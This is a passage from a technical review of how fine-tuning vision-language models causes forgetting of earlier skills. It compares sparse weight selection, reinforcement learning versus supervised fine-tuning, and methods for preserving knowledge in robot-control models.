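$H$ describes the curvature of the new task's loss. The correction $C$ adjusts the kept weights to compensate for the changes the method undid. Weight averaging keeps part of every change, whereas Model Tailor keeps a few changes in full and drops the rest.

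Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested Model Tailor on LLaVA-1.5 after training the model's projector and last 12 layers to caption everyday photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the caption score from 3.5 to 77.1 but lowered the average on eight tests of the model's original abilities from 65.5 to 54.7. Model Tailor recovered about half of that loss, bringing the average to 60.2, with a caption score of 75.4. The abstract's claim of keeping about 99% of the original abilities matches one of the InstructBLIP experiments, in which only a connector between the encoder and the language model had changed. On LLaVA-1.5, Model Tailor kept 92%.

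### Picking weights during or before training: SPIDER and Model-Dowser

SPIDER (2025) updates only some of the weights, and the selection can change during training. It ranks weights by combining their size, a common stand-in for importance to existing skills, with their accumulated gradients on the new task. According to Hwang and colleagues, storing the gradient history and the mask that marks the selected weights takes about three times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning.

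Their own method, Model-Dowser, settles the choice before training starts. It rests on a simple approximation. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $h_j$ to unit $i$ of a layer. Changing it by $\Delta W_{ij}$ changes the unit's value by $\Delta W_{ij} h_j$. If $J_i$ records how strongly each of the model's outputs responds to that unit, the output moves by about

$$\|\Delta f\| \approx \|J_i\| \cdot |\Delta W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

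Nobody knows $\Delta W_{ij}$ in advance, so Hwang and colleagues substitute the weight's current size and use the result as its importance score:

$$S_{ij} = \|J_i\| \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

A weight of 0.02 with an input of 3 scores higher than a weight of 0.2 with an input of 0.1 if both feed equally influential units. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The model writes 64 prompts of its own, starting from random tokens. No original training data are necessary.
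2. The researchers run the prompts through the model and record every $h_j$. To estimate $\|J_i\|$, they give the outputs random plus or minus signs, add them up and compute the gradient of the sum. On average, the square of this gradient equals $\|J_i\|^2$, because the cross terms cancel. They repeat this with eight sets of signs.
3. They average each weight's score over the prompts.
4. Within each layer, they mark the lowest-scoring 10% of weights as free to move and freeze the rest.
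5. They fine-tune the model with this fixed mask.

Using invented prompts instead of real questions hardly changes the scores. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.89. The formula's use of a weight's size to estimate how far it will move is more doubtful, because with an optimizer such as AdamW, small and large weights move by similar amounts per step. Removing $\|J_i\|$ lowered the caption score from 123.6 to 116.0 and the average on old tests from 59.1 to 58.4. Hwang and colleagues did not report a version without $|W_{ij}|$.

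### When tuning reaches the earlier layers

Previous tests usually changed only the final layers of the language model, such as the last 12 for Model Tailor and fewer than five for SPIDER. Hwang and colleagues extended tuning to earlier layers, training LLaVA-1.5 7B and NVILA-Lite 2B, a smaller open VLM from Nvidia, for five passes over 10,000 examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5's last 20 layers on captions lowered its average score on six older tests from 61.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning all 32 layers lowered the average to 4.5, and the captions were hardly better than when only the last 20 were trained. With Model-Dowser, the average was about 59 in both cases. These results fit the layer experiments on LLaVA-OneVision, where large losses also seemed to require changes to early and late layers together.

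Model Tailor and two similar methods stayed stable when training covered up to the last 16 layers, but their scores on the old tests fell sharply when it covered more. When NVILA's last 20 layers were tuned on captions, Model Tailor averaged 28.3 on those tests, compared with 62.3 for the original model and 24.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. The next table gives the same average after tuning the last 20 layers on ImageNet-R, with results for LLaVA-1.5 at three learning rates.

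| Method | NVILA, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | LLaVA-1.5, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | LLaVA-1.5, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | LLaVA-1.5, $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| All weights in the 20 layers | 21.7 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 5.1 |
| Model Tailor | 33.4 | 55.9 | 41.6 | 11.8 |
| SPIDER | 45.1 | 57.3 | 48.4 | 11.0 |
| Model-Dowser | 58.8 | 59.9 | 57.4 | 46.8 |

Model-Dowser leads at all three learning rates Hwang and colleagues tested, and they conclude that its advantage doesn't come from a particular rate. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the rate. Model-Dowser is 42 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning at $10^{-4}$ and only 7 ahead at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. They didn't try $10^{-6}$, the rate at which Li and colleagues saw little forgetting when they tuned the whole language model.

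Both groups used the benchmark that trains a model on five domains in sequence. Model-Dowser finished with a mean accuracy of 66.6%, while Li and colleagues reached 66.9% just by tuning the language model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The low learning rate did about as well as the careful choice of weights, although the scoring can't have been identical, because the original model's scores differ somewhat between the two papers. In Hwang and colleagues' run, Model-Dowser also kept an average of 61.2 on nine general tests, down from 63.9, whereas ordinary fine-tuning at their learning rate lowered the average to 40.2.

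Some of the losses in these experiments come from the answer format. After training on IconQA, which has multiple-choice questions about diagrams, the ordinarily tuned NVILA model scored 0.0 on two tests that require written answers and 0.1 on a third. It scored 78.0 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, compared with 78.1 before training. On the two tests where ordinary tuning scored zero, SPIDER scored 13.0 and 23.7, Model Tailor 44.6 and 53.0, and Model-Dowser 71.2 and 62.2, close to the original 70.8 and 62.3. These scores show that Model Tailor can beat SPIDER, and that a good mask may often be preserving the model's tendency to answer in the requested format.

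### How much does the choice of weights matter?

Hwang and colleagues also ran a simple control in which they picked the trainable weights at random. These are LLaVA-1.5's averages on the old tests after training on ImageNet-R, this time with weights from all 32 layers:

| Share of weights updated | Random choice | Model-Dowser's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| 25% | 43.3 | 48.2 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 27.9 |
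| 75% | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| 100% | 9.4 | 9.4 |

Accuracy on the new task was between 88% and 90% in every run. With the recommended 10% of weights updated, choosing them by score prevented 1.2 points more forgetting than choosing them at random, while updating 10% of the weights instead of all of them prevented about 45 points. Scoring helps most when 50% of the weights are updated, but there is little reason to update that many, since the model forgets much more than at 10% and learns the new task hardly any better.

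The comparison with SPIDER also looks unfair, because SPIDER updated 50% of the weights in the layers it trained and Model-Dowser updated 10%. In the control, updating a random 10% of the weights across all 32 layers preserved an average of 54.6, more than SPIDER preserved when it trained only the last 20 layers. Much of Model-Dowser's lead may therefore come from changing fewer weights.

The square-root estimate applied earlier to attention tuning implies that training a random 10% of the weights shortens the update to $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ of its full length, nearly the same reduction as averaging with $\beta = 0.3$. Both methods may work well mainly because they keep the model closer to its original weights.

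### Choosing by component or by weight

The evidence favours choosing by component in practice because it is simpler, but it doesn't establish that components are the better unit to select. Attention tuning and gate-and-up tuning need no scores, masks or extra copies of the model, and on LLaVA-OneVision they matched or beat the softer methods. Model-Dowser needs an extra scoring step and about as much training memory as ordinary fine-tuning, and at 10%, choosing by its scores is little better than choosing at random.

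No experiment compares the two approaches directly. Hwang and colleagues never tuned only the attention projections or only the gate and up matrices, and Zhu and colleagues never tested a sparse mask. The two studies also use different models, tasks, training lengths and learning rates. Hwang and colleagues' experiments include neither counting nor clock reading, the two tasks that did the most harm on LLaVA-OneVision. A fair comparison would also give every method the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate, rank or mixing coefficient.

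The most useful experiment still missing is a test of a random mask in Zhu and colleagues' setup. The attention projections make up about 13% of the language model's weights, close to the 10% that worked well when Hwang and colleagues chose weights at random. If updating a random 13% caused as little forgetting and as much learning as tuning attention, the choice of attention would not matter. The gate-and-up result is harder to explain by the number of weights updated, since this tuning changes 58% of the language model's weights and lost only 2.1 points on average. Updating a random half of LLaVA-1.5's weights caused far more forgetting, but with a higher learning rate and five passes through the data.

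## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues compared components using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers. Several studies find that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting, even when every weight is trained, so the training signal may matter as much as the choice of which weights to train.

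### One counting question under both methods

Suppose a model sees a picture of two boots and the question "How many boots are there?", and the reference answer is "There are two boots." Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of that exact sentence, token by token. It continues after the model has learned to count the boots correctly, because the loss keeps falling until the sentence has a probability of one.

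Most of the reinforcement-learning studies use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checking program gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here is an invented group of five answers, with a reward of 1 for the right number in any wording:

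| Answer written by the model | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1.22 |
| There are two boots. | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.82 |
| There is one boot. | 0 | −0.82 |
| Knitted boots. | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the other three less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Many versions also subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from a frozen reference model.

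A model that habitually answers "2" can keep doing so under GRPO. Once all five answers to a question are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question changes the weights only through the penalty. The same happens when all five answers are wrong, so the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right.

*S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of this kind of training. If the group contains only the reference answer, and its reward of 1 is used directly as the advantage, the gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

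### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the further training moves a model's answers on the new task from those of the original model, the more the model forgets. They measure this shift as the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task's inputs, so they need no data from older tasks to compute it.

The boots question shows why reinforcement learning might keep this divergence small. Suppose the original model answers "2" with probability 0.3, "There are two boots." with probability 0.1, and something wrong otherwise. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale the rest, the two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The model is now always right, and its answers diverge from the old ones by ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. A model that always writes the reference sentence is also always right, but its divergence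 is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the closest distribution that is always correct. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. Real neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains why reinforcement learning tends to find close solutions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

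Most of their large-model evidence comes from language-only experiments. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 text model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six general text benchmarks. Across dozens of runs with different settings, GRPO without a KL penalty improved the new task while old scores barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting. A quadratic function of KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variance in the language models' forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). Reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting in a robot-control task. None of the experiments taught a VLM to answer questions about pictures.

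Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation more thoroughly on a small three-layer network. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to answer any even digit with an even number and any odd digit with an odd one, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Supervised fine-tuning used one arbitrary set, such as 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The relationship between divergence and forgetting had an $R^2$ of 0.96 and was the same for two different sets of supervised labels.

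They then chose the correct labels closest to the original model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation alone because it changes the target answers while keeping the training supervised.

In the same small network, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. This weakens the earlier suggestion that attention tuning and sparse masks work mainly by keeping the weights close to their original values, though a three-layer network is very different from a VLM. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning protects a model by changing only a few weights. The updates looked sparse only because a low-precision number format rounded small changes away. With higher precision, the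 sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

The researchers compared four methods on the science questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning explained its advantage. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, both right and wrong. A simpler method trained only on the model's own correct answers and performed much like GRPO. The other two methods trained on outside answers, one with wrong answers as negative examples and one without, and both caused more forgetting. On-policy training, which uses the current model's own answers, therefore explained the advantage better than learning from mistakes did.

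*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found in similar experiments that KL divergence only partly predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for how a large shift on a new task damages older skills.

### Jigsaw puzzles with three sources of answers

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested how training answers affect VLMs. They cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled them and asked Qwen2.5-VL for the correct order. Before training, neither the 3-billion-parameter model nor the 7-billion-parameter model solved any of the 100 test puzzles. The models could still learn through GRPO because the reward gave partial credit for each correctly placed tile, so wrong answers could receive different rewards.

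The researchers also ran supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of answers: the correct order alone, the order preceded by reasoning that GPT-4o had written, and the order preceded by reasoning from the GRPO-trained model. They kept only the GRPO model's correct solutions, about 65% of the training samples. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original | GRPO | Supervised, order only | Supervised, GPT-4o reasoning | Supervised, GRPO model's reasoning |
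|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Locating described objects (RefCOCO) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| General questions (MMStar) | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| Object hallucination (POPE) | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

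The three supervised runs used the same learning rate and batch size and learned the puzzles about equally well, yet their RefCOCO scores fell by anywhere from 8.6 to 57.2 points. Training length can't explain this, because the most damaging run took 400 steps and the least damaging took 3,000. The choice of training answers has a large effect on how much the model loses.

Much of the worst damage was to the answer format. After training on tile orders alone, the model often responded to requests to locate an object with a list of numbers instead of the required coordinates and label. The score of zero on multiple-choice MMStar also suggests that the answers were unusable, as did similar scores after training on counting. Reasoning text makes the training answers more varied, which may protect old answer formats in the same way as Chen and colleagues' rewritten examples.

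Format can't as easily explain why GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting than the GRPO model's, since both kinds of answer contain reasoning followed by a tile order. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model gave the GRPO model's text a higher probability. They connect this to forgetting through a property of gradient descent. For two examples $u$ and $v$, one training step on $u$ changes the log-probability of $v$ by approximately

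$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta\,\nabla \log \pi(u) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(v)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an example. The dot product is the same if $u$ and $v$ are swapped, so if training on old knowledge made a piece of reasoning more likely, training on that reasoning should support the old knowledge. This symmetry holds for small steps from the same weights, but applying it to all of pretraining requires the dot products to stay roughly stable. Text can also be likely for reasons unrelated to the skills the benchmarks measure.

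A further experiment suggests that the reasoning doesn't have to be good. The researchers stopped GRPO after one pass through the data, when the model solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They took its reasoning, attached the correct tile orders and trained the original model on the result. This model learned the puzzles and retained old skills about as well as the one trained on the later solutions. Most of the reasoning had presumably led to wrong answers originally, so familiar wording may protect old skills more than sound reasoning does.

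Supervised fine-tuning on the GRPO model's reasoning closed 78% of the gap on RefCOCO between supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning and GRPO itself. The remaining gap could be because GRPO keeps sampling new answers during training, or because its learning rate was a tenth of the rate used for supervised fine-tuning.

### The learning rate favors reinforcement learning

The same difference in learning rates affects one of the most direct comparisons on VLMs. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, ScienceQA accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end, and accuracy dropped an average of 10.4 points from each task's best score. On MMMU, which was not used in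 training, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%.

Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. The same tenfold reduction prevented most of the forgetting in Li and colleagues' supervised runs on ImageNet, so some of the gap that Lai and colleagues found may come from the learning rate. Batch sizes also differed, at 24 for supervised fine-tuning and 512 for reinforcement learning.

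Shenfeld and colleagues made a fairer comparison by trying several learning rates for each method. But the lowest supervised rate in their language-model experiments was $10^{-5}$, so they didn't test whether supervised fine-tuning could match GRPO at a lower rate. In the CIFAR experiments described earlier, *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* varied both training length and learning rate, and GRPO caused little forgetting at any setting. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to tolerate a wider range of settings, at least on those tasks, but this doesn't establish that it beats a well-tuned supervised run.

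Lai and colleagues offer another explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They find that it concentrates its updates on questions the model can already answer meaningfully. Questions beyond the model's ability contribute little harmful change, they find, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is wrong. They also find that neither the KL penalty nor written reasoning is the main reason for the reduced forgetting.

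### Forgetting that remains under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning still causes heavy forgetting in some sequences of tasks. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on ten groups of image classes in turn, with five labeled pictures per class, and tested it on all the classes after the last stage. In the next table, RaPO is their modified version of GRPO, and forgetting is the average drop from each earlier group's best accuracy, so larger numbers are worse.

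| Image collection | Final accuracy: supervised | Final accuracy: GRPO | Final accuracy: RaPO | Forgetting: supervised | Forgetting: GRPO | Forgetting: RaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 64.5 | 74.7 | 85.9 | 39.8 | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 28.2 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 66.9 | 28.9 | 20.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 15.9 | 46.8 | 62.4 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 16.9 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.1 | 28.7 | 45.2 | 71.3 | 45.5 | 19.1 |

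GRPO caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on all four collections, but the model still lost 20 to 46 points. The task design may explain part of this loss. Each prompt lists every class name introduced so far, but during training the correct answer is always one of the newest. A model can therefore earn rewards by favoring new names, much as a model trained on counting can favor numbers. When the researchers kept the classes the same and changed only the picture style, both methods caused little forgetting. On DomainNet, the loss was 1.3 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 with GRPO.

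GRPO gives equally rewarded answers the same advantage, but Lou and colleagues noticed that such answers could differ greatly in their KL divergence from the model saved after the previous task. When they removed the reward from correct answers with above-average divergence, forgetting decreased. Removing it from those with below-average divergence increased forgetting. These opposite results are good evidence that divergence itself affects forgetting in VLMs.

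RaPO turns this into a gradual bonus. For each answer, it averages the log ratio of the current model's token probabilities to the previous model's. It sets negative averages to zero, which gives a drift $D$, and then uses the reward

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,e^{-20D}$$

Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.10 receive bonuses of about 0.41 and 0.07, so training favors the answer with less drift. RaPO also replaces the standard deviation within each group with a running average that carries over between tasks, which prevents sudden jumps in the size of the advantages. On ImageNet-R, the drift bonus alone reduced forgetting from 20.0 points to 8.4, the running average alone to 13.2, and the two together to 4.7.

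The usual KL penalty helped much less, reducing forgetting under GRPO from 22.9 points to 20.0. According to Lou and colleagues, the penalty restrains the whole update but doesn't change which of several equally rewarded answers training favors.

A model can also have low divergence on the new task and still get worse at other tasks. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on reasoning problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The model's score on LISA, a test of segmenting objects in pictures, fell from 65.13 to 57.58. Seven of the other eight scores rose, including MMMU-Pro from 25.55 to 33.87, so the model got worse at a particular skill rather than in general.

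Mixing general data into the training kept the LISA score at 65.18. Adding a KL penalty to that mixture left it at 65.08 but lowered MMMU-Pro from 31.91 to 29.59. Phan and colleagues point out that such penalties compare outputs only on the current training questions, so they cannot guarantee that the model keeps unrelated skills. Their own method, which mixes in general data and adjusts how much each reward counts during training, raised LISA to 67.24 and MMMU-Pro to 34.15.

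### Less forgetting because of less learning

A model can also retain old skills because it has learned little from the new training. In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on eight tasks in sequence, ranging from interpreting satellite images to operating software through its graphical interface.

| Method | Average score just after each task | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks after the seventh task | Average change on earlier tasks after the eighth task |
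|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.67 | 60.13 | −39.38 | −10.54 |
| GRPO | 60.41 | 54.70 | −5.77 | −5.96 |
| ReMax | 64.66 | 53.04 | −11.66 | −12.74 |

GRPO caused less forgetting, but supervised fine-tuning learned so much more that it finished 5.4 points ahead. Here too, the size of the forgetting gap depended on when training stopped. GRPO's advantage was nearly 34 points after the seventh task, mathematics and logic, but less than 5 after the eighth, which used no data from the earlier tasks. Most of the forgetting seen in supervised fine-tuning after the mathematics stage was therefore temporary.

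ReMax, another reinforcement-learning method, compares one sampled answer with the model's most likely answer instead of comparing a group of sampled answers. It also trains on the model's own answers but ended with slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, so on-policy training alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. Liu and colleagues reduced the final forgetting to 1.32 points with a method called RAPO, which gives less weight to examples with unreliable rewards or uncertain outputs. RAPO's average final score was 59.38, still just below that of supervised fine-tuning.

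GRPO learned even less in the S-GRPO experiments, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had to write captions in the style of the COCO dataset. The reward was all or nothing, so many groups contained only failures and gave no training signal. S-GRPO replaces one failed answer in such a group with the reference caption. In a group of five, the reference then has an advantage of +2 and each failed answer has −0.5.

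| Method | Caption score (CIDEr) | General vision score (MME) | Following instructions (IFEval, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.23 | 2,333 | 62.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, all weights | 1.02 | 735 | 20.7 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.77 | 1,934 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 0.27 | 2,302 | 65.1 |
| S-GRPO | 1.01 | 2,301 | 65.0 |

S-GRPO matched the caption score of full supervised fine-tuning with almost none of the forgetting. It depends on outside captions, which complicates the case for training only on a model's own answers. However, it uses them only when the model fails, alongside four of the model's own answers and with a KL penalty. When Yan and colleagues put the reference caption into every group, the caption score stayed about the same, but MME fell to 2,210 and IFEval to 60.7%. Using outside captions sparingly therefore reduced forgetting, although even constant use caused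 far less of it than full supervised fine-tuning did.

### Training signal and choice of component

Reinforcement learning and attention tuning may reduce forgetting for a similar reason, by keeping the model's outputs close to those of the original model. The best evidence for this comes from Zhu and colleagues' distillation run on LLaVA-OneVision, which penalized nearly the same quantity that Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting. With this penalty, training the full MLP blocks kept scores on old tasks almost as high as attention tuning did without it.

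The two approaches could still work differently. Reinforcement learning favors solutions that change the model's outputs little on the new task. Attention tuning may allow a large change there but prevent it from spreading to captions and other unrelated inputs. Zhu and colleagues measured outputs on captions, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured them on the new task, so their results don't show whether the two approaches work the same way. A further experiment could compare attention and MLP tuning at equal counting accuracy. If both had the same divergence on counting questions but MLP tuning caused more forgetting, divergence on the new task would not explain why the choice of component affects forgetting.

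None of the studies discussed here trains individual components separately with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues updated all the weights with both methods, as did Liu and colleagues. Yan and colleagues compared LoRA with full tuning, but only under supervised fine-tuning. The earlier studies that tested encoder quality after reinforcement learning examined the encoder on its own only after training.

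A direct experiment would tune either the whole language model or only its attention projections, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in separate runs. Each run would use a suitable learning rate, and the runs would be compared at equal accuracy on the new task. Lou and colleagues' image-classification sequences would suit this experiment because models trained with GRPO still forget enough on them for any further benefit from freezing weights to show.

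## Fine-tuning vision-language models to control robots

Robot control is a severe test of how much learning to produce new outputs disrupts a VLM's old ones. It requires a rapid stream of precise movements, which an ordinary VLM never learned to produce. Models that count objects, name birds or write captions still produce text, even when the answer format is new.

### How a VLM learns to produce actions

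A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further on recordings of robots performing tasks, usually controlled by a person. It takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin" and often the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs an action chunk, a short series of movements. For a typical arm, each movement consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The usual training method, behavior cloning, teaches the model to copy the recorded movements.

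*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to produce these numbers. One is to divide the range of each number into bins and give each bin a token, so the language model predicts actions the same way it predicts words. This is slow, because a chunk of 50 movements needs 350 tokens. Even with compressed tokens, one model took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement.

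The other way adds a smaller network, the action expert, which uses the language model's internal vectors to produce the whole chunk at once. It usually learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

and teaches the expert to predict the difference $\omega - a$ for any $\tau$ between 0 and 1. To act, the expert starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps. The expert's weights start out random, so early in training it sends poor gradients back into the language model. If the loss covers only actions, nothing in it rewards the model for still being able to write.

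### Scores near zero after robot training

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B on robot recordings and tested their general visual abilities. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing the robot recordings one to one with general visual questions did not prevent a steep decline. The same ratio had helped considerably in Li and colleagues' ImageNet runs, but in those runs the old and new tasks both required lettered answers.

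We can learn almost nothing from the POPE score about whether the model can still see the objects. If the score is accuracy, it is so far below chance that the answers must have been unusable, as after counting training. If it is F1, another common measure for POPE, a model that always answered "no" would also score zero.

Other VLAs show the same pattern. *VLA-GSE* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA, an early open model that outputs action tokens, scored exactly 0 on seven of eight vision-language tests, including multiple-choice ones. The VLM family it came from scored between 17.5 and 66.2 on those seven.

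The failure can be much worse than a wrong answer format. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to describe scenes. Its captions included "Wood Wood Wood" and "@Water @@". The counting-trained models described earlier still wrote fluent sentences, but π0.5 had largely lost that ability. Some of its words matched objects in the scene, so it had kept some visual knowledge.

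A test that needs no written answers measures that knowledge more fairly. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) put two pictures on a simulated table and had the robot answer a question by placing a cube on one of them. They ran each of 1,720 questions twice, swapping the pictures the second time, so a robot that always chose the same side would score 50%. Seven VLAs did well on simple visual concepts but fell much further behind their original VLMs on richer ones. The answer format therefore can't explain the whole loss, although some errors could come from poor control of the arm or a failure to connect knowledge with movement.

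Kachaev and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from each layer's vectors. The classifiers were most accurate on the middle layers and less accurate on the upper ones, and they sometimes predicted the correct answer even when the robot chose the wrong picture. This resembles the pattern in LLaVA-OneVision, where the last few layers contributed most of the output shift. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a 2026 review, still describes the evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training as limited.

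### Keeping a frozen copy of the model

TwinBrainVLA, the system that Yu and colleagues built in response to the POPE result, runs two copies of the same VLM side by side. One stays frozen and the other learns to control the robot. In each attention block, the trainable copy can draw on both:

$$K = [\mathrm{sg}(K_{\text{frozen}});\, K_{\text{trainable}}], \qquad V = [\mathrm{sg}(V_{\text{frozen}});\, V_{\text{trainable}}]$$

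The semicolon joins the two lists of vectors, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the enclosed values as constants. Freezing one copy preserves its original abilities, but the trainable copy can lose them.

TwinBrainVLA, which uses two 4-billion-parameter copies of Qwen3-VL, succeeded 64.5% of the time on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. An ordinary VLA with one copy reached 55.2%, and one built from the 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.3%, so the extra weights alone don't explain the gain. When Yu and colleagues trained both copies instead of one, success fell to 58.8%. Keeping one copy's visual knowledge intact seems to help the robot, but it requires running two VLMs.

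Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, use the frozen copy only during training. Their method, Anchor-Align, adds a penalty whenever the trainable model's internal vectors $H^S$ move away from the frozen model's vectors $H^A$ for the same image and instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D} \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i,j}\left(H^S_u[i,j] - H^A_u[i,j]\right)^2$$

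The sums run over the language model's layers $D$, the $N$ image and text positions, and the $d$ entries of each vector. This penalty applies at every layer, whereas distillation, as Zhu and colleagues used it, constrains only the final token probabilities. A second loss teaches the model to name the direction of the recorded movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same image.

Without these additions, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, within 10,000 steps. Anchor-Align kept about 65% of the original accuracy. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes instructions, objects and positions after training, it also raised success from 61.0% to 71.9%. Anchoring alone reached 68.1%, so it accounts for much of the gain. Freezing the backbone (the VLM without its action parts) gave only 43.1%.

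In one test, Dalal and colleagues trained a real robot arm to pick up a green mug and then asked it for a pink one. After ordinary training, the robot still picked up the green mug in 90% of trials. With Anchor-Align, it picked up the pink mug every time but put it on the plate in only 40% of trials.

### Blocking gradients from the action expert

Knowledge insulation, the method that Driess and colleagues propose, lets the backbone change but shields it from the action expert's gradients. The expert's attention output is

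$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the value vectors of the backbone and the expert, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights that the expert's positions give to each. A stop-gradient on the backbone's keys completes the block. The expert can therefore use everything the backbone computes, but its errors never alter the backbone's weights.

The backbone still has to learn about movement, so it also learns to predict the same actions as discrete tokens and trains on general image-and-text data. The robot uses only the expert's fast, continuous output. Driess and colleagues found that freezing the entire backbone gave 0% performance on the tasks they cite, because its original vectors did not contain enough of the information the robot needed.

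When told to put a named object into a kitchen drawer, the insulated model followed instructions better and succeeded more often than versions without the block. On table clearing, π0, an earlier model trained through its action expert alone, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. However, models without the block could also follow instructions well if their training included general image-and-text data, so the benefits of the block and the added data partly overlap.

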